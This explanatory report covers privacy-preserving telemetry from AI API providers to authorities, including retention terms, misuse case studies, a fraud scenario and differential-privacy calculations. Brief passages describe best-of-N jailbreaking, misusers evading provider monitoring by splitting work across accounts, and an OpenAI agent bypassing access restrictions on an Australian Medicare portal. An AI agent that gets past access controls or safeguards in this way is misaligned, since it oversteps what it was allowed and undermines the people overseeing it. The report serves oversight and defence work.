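# Privacy-preserving telemetry between AI API providers and public authorities for detecting large-scale harm

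## What would be shared, by whom and for what purpose

Telemetry is regular, structured data about a system's use that software sends automatically to another party. Phone makers use it to find out why apps crash. In AI governance, the term refers to a proposal under which companies that run AI models would send public authorities data on how people use those models, in a form that reveals large-scale harm without exposing individual users. The authority might be a regulator, a government safety institute, a cybersecurity agency or the police.

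The proposal matters most for models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell through an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send requests to the model. ChatGPT users deal with OpenAI directly, but someone who types into a language app or a bank's help window may be using the same model, and OpenAI may not know who they are.

### The chain from user to authority

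The end user types into a product. The downstream developer, the business that built the product, has the user's account, payment details and history. Its software sends the user's words in a request to the API provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. Duolingo, for example, built its Duolingo Max tutor on OpenAI's GPT-4. A reseller may stand between the two, buying access in bulk and passing it on, or a cloud platform may run a model that another company developed, as Microsoft does on Azure for the French company Mistral. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, use the Duolingo and Mistral examples to map who holds which information. They note that the company hosting the model receives and processes the usage data, while users and developers often expect it to treat that data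 as private.

An API request contains a key that identifies the paying account, along with the name of the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, such as "you are a patient Spanish tutor"), the messages so far, and descriptions of any tools the model may call, such as a web search. It doesn't have to include the end user's name, age or address, so the provider may have the conversation without knowing who the user is. The developer holds that information. Under a contract setting called zero data retention, the provider does not keep prompts and responses after answering. The public authority has neither the conversation nor the user's identity unless somebody sends them.

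Even the paying account may not identify who is using a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that a reseller used to give more than a dozen unrelated customers access to Anthropic's model, Claude. The customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and one of them drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Sometimes the users themselves do not know which model is answering them. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi.

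Telemetry from API providers will not cover models that people run on their own hardware. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy without sending requests to an API provider.

Usage data is sensitive. Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* that people confide worries, feelings and even thoughts of violence in text that they address to no other person. Companies store that text on servers where software and staff can read it. Usage data can also expose business secrets. Anthropic found internal code and live credentials from several large Chinese companies in the traffic that Moonshot passed on.

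### Three kinds of large-scale harm

A campaign can spread over so many accounts that no one could detect it by looking at a single account. The largest that Anthropic describes was illicit distillation, the covert training of one model on another's answers. Operators whom Anthropic links to the Chinese technology company Alibaba ran more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the operators moved their traffic to another. They inserted the same prompt into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning, and that repetition is visible only when someone compares accounts. This campaign mainly harmed Anthropic, so a police force might take little interest, but espionage and influence operations can spread in the same way.

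Other harms are minor one by one and serious only in total, and fraud is the obvious example. A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy refills once they ran through a message quota. The system prompt looked like that of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the billing was visible inside any exchange. A user who buys a few more messages has lost little and may never complain. Twenty-five thousand such users in a fortnight is a matter for a consumer regulator. (The studio also rotated through throwaway accounts, so the case has something of the coordinated campaign in it too.)

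Other uses are so rare that they barely appear in any count, yet could contribute to a catastrophe. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the US who was using Claude to plan work on highly pathogenic bird flu, including mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread. Such viruses kill roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but do not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, behind an auto-generated email address and rented US servers. Anthropic judged Claude's help mostly clerical, since the company's safeguards had pushed the researcher onto older, weaker models. Such cases are hard to act on partly because the same research could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early.

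### Four things an authority could receive

Detection usually begins with a misuse classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score an exchange for a category of harm such as weapons or fraud. If the score passes a threshold the provider chose, the system blocks the answer or flags the exchange for review. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also catches more innocent users.

Classifiers work on content, which does not always show whether a request is meant to cause harm. Anthropic reports that its biological classifier, by design, let two research projects on toxins proceed largely unimpeded. A redesigned toxin may be a painkiller or a weapon, and the text of a technical request does not reliably reveal which one the user wants.

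The company can then report to an authority in several ways. A **referral** is a report to the police or another authority about an identified user. In the process Cheon and colleagues describe, software flags a conversation, staff read it and decide whether to report it, the company passes on the text and perhaps the account details, and prosecutors may later use both as evidence. In September 2026 a Florida woman wrote to Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun; Anthropic contacted the authorities, who arrested her. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. The account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the following February. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure, so outsiders can't tell whether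 it is high or low. A referral also requires a name, and when people use a model through a developer's application, the API provider may have only the developer's name.

An **incident report** describes a harmful event involving a model, and some laws now require such reports. In September 2026 OpenAI apologised to Australia and named four agencies that its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had bypassed access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health scheme. OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to patient records. It had told the Australian authorities on 10 September, more than two months after the event. OpenAI also promised that month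 to publish cases of model misbehaviour, including cases that harmed nobody (The Standard, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). Authorities would get only the same information from these publications as any other reader.

A **safety signal** is a short message from a provider reporting that it has detected a type of suspected misuse, without the underlying text. It might contain a category, a time, a severity and a coded account number. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape human control, says that cloud companies and API providers hold the richest signals. It proposes that providers voluntarily share indicators of anomalous activity, but not their proprietary data, much as financial firms share fraud signals through consortia. In the dating-app case, the studio used Claude for the conversations and other providers' models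 to suggest replies for the real people it had hired and to make profile pictures, so each provider saw only part of the operation. Anthropic shared its findings with the other companies after it had investigated. With a standing exchange, the providers could have combined what they saw sooner.

An **aggregate statistic** is a count or rate over many users that doesn't identify any of them. Stein and colleagues suggest figures that governments could ask for, including declined requests, account closures, volume of use by industry or region, and the intended purpose of requests, such as screening CVs. The UK's Office for National Statistics already receives aggregated data from payment companies. But requiring companies to report how much misuse they find gives them a reason to look less hard, and the figures may also help attackers.

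How far each form could reveal each kind of harm follows from what it contains:

| | Campaign over many accounts | Many small harms | Rare catastrophic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral | Only once the provider has linked the accounts and has someone to name | Hardly; each case is too minor | Yes, if the provider spots the use and can identify the user |
| Incident report | After an attack, if someone traces it to a model | Only if someone adds up the cases | Possibly too late |
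| Safety signal | Yes, especially if several providers report the same marker | In part, as signals of one type pile up | Yes, as a reason to investigate |
| Aggregate statistic | At most as an unexplained rise | Yes, if the classifier recognises the harm | No; one case disappears in the total |

The condition after "if" in the aggregate row may not hold. A count of flagged conversations includes only what a classifier can detect within a conversation, and the dating-app conversations contained almost nothing to detect. A count of accounts running near-identical system prompts might have worked better. For rare uses, privacy protection directly hinders detection. Differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a published result barely depends on any one person's data, would by design hide a lone bird-flu researcher. An authority worried about pandemics therefore needs a different disclosure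 from one worried about scams, and it will have to accept more intrusion to get it.

### How the proposal developed

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, argued that AI technologies such as facial recognition and deepfakes kept surprising governments because governments lacked detailed and timely information. They wanted governments to build their own capacity to measure AI, including early-warning systems and national monitoring of concrete cases of harm.

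A footnote to Whittlestone and Clark's plan specifies that governments would analyse what is commercially available and would seek no more access to company information than a standard customer could expect. The plan did leave room for industry and government to share confidential information about emerging security threats. Customer-level access falls well short of telemetry, because a customer can test a model for bias but cannot see other customers' traffic, where API misuse happens. Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that without public monitoring the gap between what companies and governments know would widen. Five years later, Anthropic, where Clark was already working in 2021, expects AI providers to keep gaining a view of real-world threats that governments lack.

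Stein and colleagues applied the proposal to information held inside the companies. They use "interconnected" monitoring to mean monitoring that links different sorts of information about a released model (which products it goes into, how people use those products, and what incidents follow) and ties that information to specific remedies, so that a finding leads to a changed safeguard or a withdrawn feature. They would let governments request data on a voluntary basis or require it by law. Voluntary requests are quicker and more flexible, but they depend on goodwill and may bring in the most data from the companies friendliest to government. Mandatory requests cover every company, but officials must know enough to ask for the right information.

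Stein and colleagues list four obstacles. First, users expect privacy and put personal data into prompts, so direct monitoring needs either their consent or techniques that protect their privacy. Second, somebody has to pay for monitoring, and industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives. Third, information about incidents and misuse can help future attackers. Fourth, figures on who uses AI for what can reveal gaps in the market to competitors. Stein and colleagues are not wholly sympathetic to this last concern, because commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety in other industries where governments promised companies full confidentiality.

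Later work has made the design more specific, but the doubts remain. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes an automated cloud pipeline that would retain and inspect logs only when a high-precision filter points to a particular misuse, such as pathogen development, but it questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. It also considers monitoring patterns of computing use. This could work for a task such as finding software vulnerabilities, but only if misuse takes enough extra computing to stand out from ordinary work to a cloud provider. Nobody knows whether it does or will continue to.

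By mid-2026 researchers still had to work out how to track usage while preserving privacy, how to share what providers learn from it, and how to infer real-world harm from usage data. Determined users evade individual monitoring by splitting their work across accounts or disguising their requests, and crude filters can obstruct people who probe models for flaws in good faith. *Signals in the Noise* observes that the bodies best placed to build detection, such as AI safety institutes and civil society groups, depend on short-term grants and on the companies they monitor. As a low-effort first step, it suggests checking whether existing law already permits anonymised, aggregate analysis of AI-related network traffic before anyone drafts a new law.

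## Contracts and product documents on what a provider can see

An authority can receive only the data a provider has, which depends on how the customer accesses the model. Companies set out the terms in help pages and developer guides, such as Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Data retention* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. These documents establish what a company may keep and who may read it, but they are weak evidence of what its staff actually do. When AWS reserves the right to review a customer's prompts, for example, readers can't tell from that how many it reviews.

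In consumer chat, the company runs both the app and the model, so it has the conversation and the user's account. Anthropic removes a chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. The trade publication The Stack reported in 2025 that Anthropic would keep consumer data for five years unless users opted out of training. This change did not apply to API customers. The Stack also reported that OpenAI would have a small team review chats about harming others.

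Providers store API customers' data for less time. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but if its classifiers flag a chat as a violation, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. According to Anthropic's developer guide *API and data retention*, however, the company stores no conversation content by default except for its most capable models. An outsider can't tell from these two Anthropic documents whether the company stores ordinary Claude API traffic for up to a month or doesn't store it at all.

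| Arrangement | Content | Account identity | End-user identity | Retention period | Who may read the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | Whole conversation | The user's own account | Same account | Up to 30 days after deletion; five years at Anthropic if the user allows training | The company's software, and reviewers when it flags a chat |
| API, ordinary terms | Prompts and responses | The developer's account | A coded ID, if the developer sends one | Up to 30 days; longer for flagged text | The provider's software and reviewers |
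| API under zero data retention | Prompts and responses, while the model answers | The developer's account | A coded ID, if the developer sends one | None, with legal and safety exceptions | Software during the request; staff only in the exceptions |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS processes it; the model's developer does not receive it | AWS has it | Stays with the downstream developer unless passed on | None for models such as Claude Opus 4.8; up to 30 days for flagged OpenAI traffic and all Claude Fable traffic | AWS |
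| Google Cloud | Google processes it; accounts conflict on whether Anthropic receives some of it | Google has it | Stays with the downstream developer unless passed on | Up to 90 days for suspicious prompts to most Google models; up to 30 days for all traffic to the strongest Claude and OpenAI models | Google, and in some cases the model developer's automated tools |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft processes it; for Claude, Anthropic does | Microsoft has it | Stays with the downstream developer unless passed on | Depends on the monitoring terms | Microsoft staff, unless the customer has negotiated otherwise |
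| Downloadable weights | Nothing reaches the model's developer | None | None | The operator decides | Whoever runs the copy |

A gap in the table can mean that the provider never receives the data, deletes it, or stores it without examining it. Longer retention would help only when the provider deletes data, and better analysis would help only when it leaves stored data unexamined. Neither would reveal a user whose traffic goes to another company, because the provider never receives that data.

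### Deleted after the answer

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the text still reaches the provider in readable form, because the model could not answer it otherwise. Classifiers can score the text and block the response, and providers keep some records after the text is gone. Anthropic keeps its classifiers' results. OpenAI keeps audit logs of changes to users, keys and settings. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google still records response times and token counts, which measure the length of the text.

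A provider could therefore know that an account set off the biological classifier nine times in a month without knowing what the requests contained. That count is enough for an aggregate statistic, but nobody could check whether the classifier was right or search old traffic for a newly discovered kind of scam.

ZDR also makes it hard to link requests to one another. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks under ZDR evaluate each interaction individually, while some serious risks appear only across several. One example, from Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Any one of them may look like a clumsy question. Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its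 strongest models since June 2026, and OpenAI has developed a way to scan logs that customers hold themselves.

Zero data retention (ZDR) requires the provider's approval and does not cover features that depend on storage, such as uploaded files and batch jobs. Anthropic does not block ZDR customers from using those features, so it may still store some of their text. Anthropic may also keep a flagged session for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, which also warns a customer who is misusing the model.

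An OpenAI customer who wants to store data in Japan or the United Kingdom must get approval for ZDR or for Modified Abuse Monitoring, a setting that also keeps customer content out of the abuse logs, except for some images and files. European customers have two further options. An authority in Tokyo or London would therefore find little or no text in OpenAI's abuse logs from customers who store their data in its country.

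### Logs that nobody reads

On Bedrock, AWS's cloud service for running other companies' models, AWS keeps each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer can't access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days for automated analysis. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest line of generally available models, for the same period, and AWS staff may read any of it that classifiers flag. Anthropic and OpenAI receive none of this text. If a campaign split its accounts between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, Anthropic would have text only from the accounts on its API.

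These terms can change within months. When Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to agree to send prompts and outputs to Anthropic for human review, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. By November, AWS had relabelled that setting "legacy" and no longer shared content with any model developer. An earlier version of AWS's abuse-detection terms let AWS compile classifier metrics and share them with model developers, without any customer text. Such metrics are close to the safety signals that proponents of telemetry want, but the current version omits this clause.

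Google's practice depends on the model and the contract. For most of its own models, Google Cloud logs prompts only after a classifier detects something suspicious, and authorised employees may then read them. Customers with a Master Agreement, a separate contract typically used by larger businesses, are exempt by default. For one specialised cybersecurity version of Gemini, Google may keep logs of prompts and responses in the customer's environment for up to 30 days and analyse them automatically, but its staff may not read the logs of Master Agreement customers.

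Google Cloud and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of where data goes when customers use Claude on Google's cloud. Google Cloud says anyone using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must enable data sharing with Anthropic, while Anthropic says the data stays in Google's cloud. A separate Google Cloud page provides for sharing logs of certain advanced models with certain partners but doesn't specify which models or partners. One account may be out of date, as the June terms on Bedrock soon were. A regulator would have to ask both companies which account is correct.

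On Azure, Microsoft staff and software analyse prompts and answers for harmful content and patterns of misuse. Some business customers may apply to modify that monitoring, though Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Claude on Azure is an exception because Anthropic is the data processor, meaning the company that handles the data for the customer.

Even where a provider holds its own logs, most text goes unread by design. Anthropic gives no employee default access to the conversations it retains from its strongest models. A small set of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after a classifier flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. This protects ordinary customers well, but conversations involving a harm the classifiers don't recognise, like the deception in the dating apps, can be deleted after 30 days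 without anyone having read them.

### Users the provider never sees

A downstream developer typically sends all its users' requests under its own key. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that the developer add a safety identifier, a stable code for each user that the developer makes by hashing an email address or internal ID (running it through a function that yields a scrambled string). If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold, OpenAI sends a warning and then, usually after seven days, cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can block one user instead, which gives developers a reason to add them.

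The code does not reliably identify a person. Two apps that hash their own internal IDs will produce unrelated codes for the same person, and a blocked user can open a new account with the developer unless the developer prevents it. The network address may not help either. Under ZDR, Anthropic does not accept requests directly from a browser, so the developer's server must forward them and Anthropic sees the server's address instead of the user's.

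Resellers and gateways, which give developers access to many models through one connection, add another layer between users and the model provider. Vercel, which runs a gateway, asks developers for an opaque user code and tells them to leave out personal information. OpenRouter makes the user code optional, includes it in a hashed identity and never forwards the original. Both choices protect users' privacy from the model provider but make it harder for the provider to recognise the same person elsewhere.

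Anthropic is testing a partial remedy, described in its *User Profiles*, that lets a platform register its end customers and identify the relevant customer in each request. According to Anthropic's *List User Profiles*, a profile can describe either an individual user or a company to which the platform resells Claude, with a name, country, account status and hashed email address. The platform supplies these details, and Anthropic does not verify them. An honest reseller could use profiles to make its traffic much easier to understand, but Moonshot, which passed Claude's answers off as its own model's, probably would not have registered its customers.

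The developer of a model with downloadable weights may know little more than that someone downloaded a copy. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the paper that described the filtered cloud pipeline, explains that this gap could grow because weaker models can partly catch up with stronger ones by doing more computation per answer. For instance, the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's generally superior Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by producing much more text as it worked. If tighter monitoring pushed misuse from APIs to open-weight models, the providers' counts would fall while the harm continued, and an authority with only those counts could not tell whether misuse had been deterred or had moved elsewhere.

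### A fraud group with three suppliers

Suppose a group runs a fake refund scheme. It poses as a small electronics shop to sign up for a customer-service product, and uses the product's chat assistant, built on provider A's model, to persuade victims to "confirm" their card details. The group buys access to provider B's model from a reseller and uses it to write 40,000 text messages in six languages, each with a link to the support chat. It also runs an open-weight model on rented processors to sort the victims' replies by how much money each victim seems to have.

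- The customer-service company has the shop's sign-up details, its payment card and every chat. It is best placed to notice a shop that handles refunds and never sells anything. It does not have the text messages that bring people in.
- Provider A receives the chats under the customer-service company's key, mixed with those of every other shop. Safety identifiers could make things worse, because the people typing are the victims. Blocking an identifier would cut off a victim and leave the group's account open.
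- The reseller knows who pays it, or at least which card does. It can read the messages if it keeps them.
- Provider B receives requests for polite delivery notices under the reseller's key. Real couriers send almost identical ones.
- The company that rents out the processors has a payment record and hours of use, but not the text.
- The open-weight model's developer has a download count at most.

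The companies have no common name to search for. The group can use a different email address and card with each supplier, and different email addresses produce different hashes. The web address of the support chat does connect two parts of the scheme, because it appears both in provider B's messages and on the customer-service company's systems. However, if the reseller's account runs under ZDR, provider B no longer has the messages by the time anyone thinks to look for that address. In any case, the companies can't see the sorting or the losses, which show up at the victims' banks.

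### Identity checks and cloud monitoring

Know-your-customer checks, which banks use to verify who opens an account, are the obvious remedy for hidden users. In early 2024 the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, argued in *Generative AI Should Be Developed and Deployed Responsibly at Every Level* that AI companies imposed almost no safety requirements on businesses using their APIs. The think tank wanted providers to enforce their usage policies, use better tools to manage API access, and take reports from users and downstream developers. Safety identifiers and user profiles partly meet these requests, but both are voluntary. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* likewise advises developers to make users log in and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces risk further, though linking to an existing account may not suit every product.

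In the refund scheme, a check on the "shop" would at least force the group to find a front company or a stolen identity. A check on the reseller would establish only that it is a real business, unless it also had to check its own customers. Such checks would also apply to everyone else, including people who ask a chatbot about an illness or an abusive partner because they don't have to give a name. Every company that checked documents would hold a new store of them that thieves could target. Goemans and colleagues note that critics have judged identity checks by cloud companies incompatible with other rules, such as privacy rules.

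The case for checks on customers is stronger when they help clear innocent users. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a content warning together with a spike in computing use could justify opening specific logs, unless the activity fits a verified customer's legitimate purposes. Anthropic's user profiles can already include a "trust grant" for cybersecurity, marked active, pending or rejected. With an active grant, a verified security tester could set off the same alarms as an attacker without anyone having to read the tester's work.

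Unlike API providers, cloud platforms could monitor open-weight models running on rented processors. Reading the content is difficult because the customer controls the software. Goemans and colleagues think it might require advances in confidential computing, which uses hardware that processes data without letting the machine's owner read it. Besides their legal and commercial doubts, they cite the need for coordination between rival clouds and the considerable overhead of inspecting content. They conclude that nobody has yet investigated in depth whether such monitoring is feasible.

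Monitoring only the amount of computing used would avoid most of the privacy problem, but it would do little against fraud. Sorting a few thousand replies takes no more computing than plenty of legitimate office work, and a group that bought its own machine would drop out of view. For schemes like this one, requiring resellers to know their customers looks more useful, since resellers combine the traffic of many strangers under a single key. The reseller could hold the identities itself and attach a stable code to each customer's requests, so the provider would not need to receive any names.

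## Theory of counting harm without exposing individuals

### Why removing names is not enough

When a reseller replaces its customers' names with stable codes, someone can often still identify the customers from very little information. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney calculated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of people in the United States. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov later matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public IMDb profiles.

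Those attacks needed structured data or a lot of skilled labour, but language models can now identify people from ordinary text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, removed names, handles and links, and gave the summaries to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users, and nine in ten of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. All 338 had publicly linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to hide their identity. But the agent also appears to have identified nine scientists from interviews about their use of AI, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publication.

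More thorough redaction offers limited protection. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, so they knew whom each interview described. They then masked the named entities, such as organisations and places, in a sample of interviews whose subjects models had already identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. People with no web presence would be harder to identify, but a provider can't assume that its users have none.

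Sharing totals is safer than sharing text, but exact totals can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose a provider reports 41 Estonian accounts flagged for biological misuse one week and 42 the next. An official who knows that only one Estonian laboratory signed up in between can reasonably guess that the new flagged account belongs to it. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017, an update of their 2006 paper) cites earlier proofs that overly accurate answers to too many questions let an attacker rebuild large parts of a database.

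### Differential privacy

Their remedy is to add random noise to each answer and to measure how much protection the noise gives. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular person. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

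The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 1 the factor e^ε is about 2.72, so if a report of "more than 100 flagged users" has a 10% chance of appearing without your data, it has at most about a 27% chance with your data. At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 11%.

This guarantee holds whatever else the recipient knows or later learns, which is its main advantage over removing names. The limit still applies if an authority combines the noisy count with leaked customer lists or analyzes it with a better model in ten years. But the guarantee doesn't prevent conclusions about groups. If a statistic protected this way shows that half the users of an obscure app are scammers, everyone on that app falls under suspicion, including people whose data the provider left out.

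The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the question, written Δ: the most that adding or removing one person can change the true answer. For a count of flagged users, Δ = 1. The standard noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If the true count is c and the noise has scale b, the probability density of publishing the value z is

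$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z-c|/b}.$$

One person can move c by at most Δ, so the distance between z and c changes by at most Δ, and the density at any z changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). Differential privacy allows a factor of e^ε. Setting the two equal gives

$$b=\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}.$$

The standard deviation of Laplace noise, the usual measure of its typical size, is √2 times b.

### Adding the noise centrally or on each device

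Suppose a service has 10 million users and ε = 1. In the central design, a trusted party has every user's true status, counts the flagged users and adds noise once. With Δ = 1, the noise has a scale of 1 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.4. The error doesn't depend on the number of users. If a scam affected 500 users, the published count would almost certainly be between 490 and 510.

In the local design, each user's device randomises its answer before sending it, so nobody collects the true answers. The method is called randomised response, and survey researchers invented it for embarrassing questions. In *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025), a device sends the truth with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite with probability q = 1 − p. At ε = 1, p is 0.731 and q is 0.269. A "yes" is then 2.72 times as likely from a flagged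 user as from an unflagged one, which is the largest ratio that ε = 1 permits.

If nobody were flagged, about 2,689,000 of the 10 million devices would still answer "yes". The collector subtracts these expected false answers and rescales. With n users and I "yes" answers, the estimated number of flagged users and its standard deviation are

$$\hat n=\frac{I-nq}{p-q},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{npq}}{p-q}=\frac{\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000\times0.731\times0.269}}{0.462}\approx 3{,}034.$$

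Five hundred flagged users add only about 231 "yes" answers, while chance alone moves the total by around 1,400, so the total cannot reveal the scam. A cleverer local method would not fix this, because *Heavy Hitters and the Structure of Local Privacy* (2017) proves that the worst-case error of any local method for estimating frequencies grows at least in proportion to √n. Raising ε to 5 would cut the error in the estimated number of flagged users to about 261, but then a single answer could be 148 times as likely from a flagged user as from an unflagged one.

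The local design works for finding common things. Apple uses it to improve Genmoji, its custom-emoji generator, by learning which prompts are popular among people who have agreed to share analytics. Apple polls devices at random about whether a fragment of text has been used on them, and sets the noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. This deliberately hides unique prompts, so the design is poor for finding a rare weapon query.

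Some harms occur at rates between these extremes. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 10 million users, those rates would mean 15,000 and 7,000 people. Randomised response would measure the larger group to within roughly 20% and the smaller one to within 43%, while the central design would measure both almost exactly.

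The central design also suits API traffic because the provider already processes the text, so adding noise on users' devices would hide from the provider only what it can already read. The design needs to limit what the authority learns. It is harder to find a trusted party to do the counting when several companies have to pool their figures, or when customers hold the logs themselves. Secure aggregation and enclaves are meant to provide the central design's accuracy without requiring trust in whoever does the counting.

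### The cost of repeating the count

An authority would want regular reports, and each one uses up some privacy. If two reports can each shift the odds by a factor of up to e^ε, together they can shift them by up to e^(2ε), so the privacy budgets add. Keeping the total within 1 over a year of weekly counts leaves ε = 1/52 for each count. This raises the noise scale from 1 to 52 and the standard deviation to √2 × 52, about 74.

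A weekly figure of 500 give or take 74 is still useful, but officials will also want it broken down. A breakdown by country doesn't increase the error in each figure if each user belongs to one country, because one person can affect only one figure. A breakdown by type of misuse does increase it, because the same person may appear in several categories, as OpenAI notes of its mental-health categories. If there are 20 categories and a single user might appear in all of them every week, the error per category reaches about 1,470, which is again too large to detect 500 victims.

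One way to reduce the error is to accept a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a tiny extra probability δ of a larger leak. The error then grows only with the square root of the number of reports. With δ at one in a million, each of the 52 weekly counts would be off by about 38.

An authority that only needs an alarm can use the sparse vector technique, in which the provider compares each week's noisy count with a noisy threshold and reports only whether it was above or below. All the "below" answers and the first "above" together use a single privacy budget, and each later alarm needs a new one. At ε = 1, the combined noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of about 6, however many weeks pass before the alarm. This seems a better fit for a safety agency than a weekly table, because in most weeks the agency would have no use for the exact number.

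### Choosing whom or what to protect

The guarantee so far has covered one person, but a provider could offer a weaker one that covers only a single event, such as one transaction (NIST, *event-level privacy*). The noise would then hide one flagged message but not the habits of somebody who sends hundreds. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system whose unit of privacy is a single upload from a device, which is closer to an event than to a person.

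The unit can also be a person within a limited period, as in Google's Community Mobility Reports on people's movements. If it were a person in one week, each of the 52 counts could have ε = 1, and the error would drop from 74 back to 1.4. But for users flagged every week, ε would add up to 52 over the year, which is hardly a guarantee at all. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes another compromise, which protects single actions with enough noise to give 99% of users a stated level of protection, and the most active 1% less.

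API customers will probably want privacy for their organisations as well as their users. A bank may object to a count that hides each of its users but reveals that the bank itself had many flags that month. Protecting a whole organisation that may contribute up to 1,000 flags means setting Δ = 1,000, which raises the error of a single count at ε = 1 to about 1,400. If the same ε had to cover 52 weekly counts, with up to 1,000 flags in each, the error of each count would be about 74,000.

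The provider could cap contributions instead. If no organisation counts for more than 10 flags, the error falls to about 14, but the cap reduces the biggest offenders' counts the most, and a customer with 3,000 flagged users counts the same as one with 10. Providers may also have little choice about which unit to protect. Without safety identifiers, a provider cannot tell whether 300 flags under one key came from 300 people or from one. It then can't limit what each person contributes, so it can promise person-level privacy only by protecting the whole account.

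### When the classifier is the bigger problem

These calculations all assume that the misuse classifier makes no mistakes. When harm is rare, its errors can be much larger than the privacy noise. Suppose that 1,000 out of a billion conversations are harmful. The classifier detects 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, which would be an excellent result.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
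|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |
| All | 1,000,899 | 998,999,101 | 1,000,000,000 |

The precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 900 divided by 1,000,899, or 0.09%, which is about one in 1,100. A provider that referred every flagged user to the police would report about a million innocent conversations along with 900 harmful ones.

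Detectors that have been tested do worse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests software that looks for AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector scored 0.879 on AUROC, the chance that it gives a random attack a higher suspicion score than a random non-attack. When 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% only one alert in 250 would be right. In the example above, the rate of harmful conversations is a thousand times lower than 0.1%.

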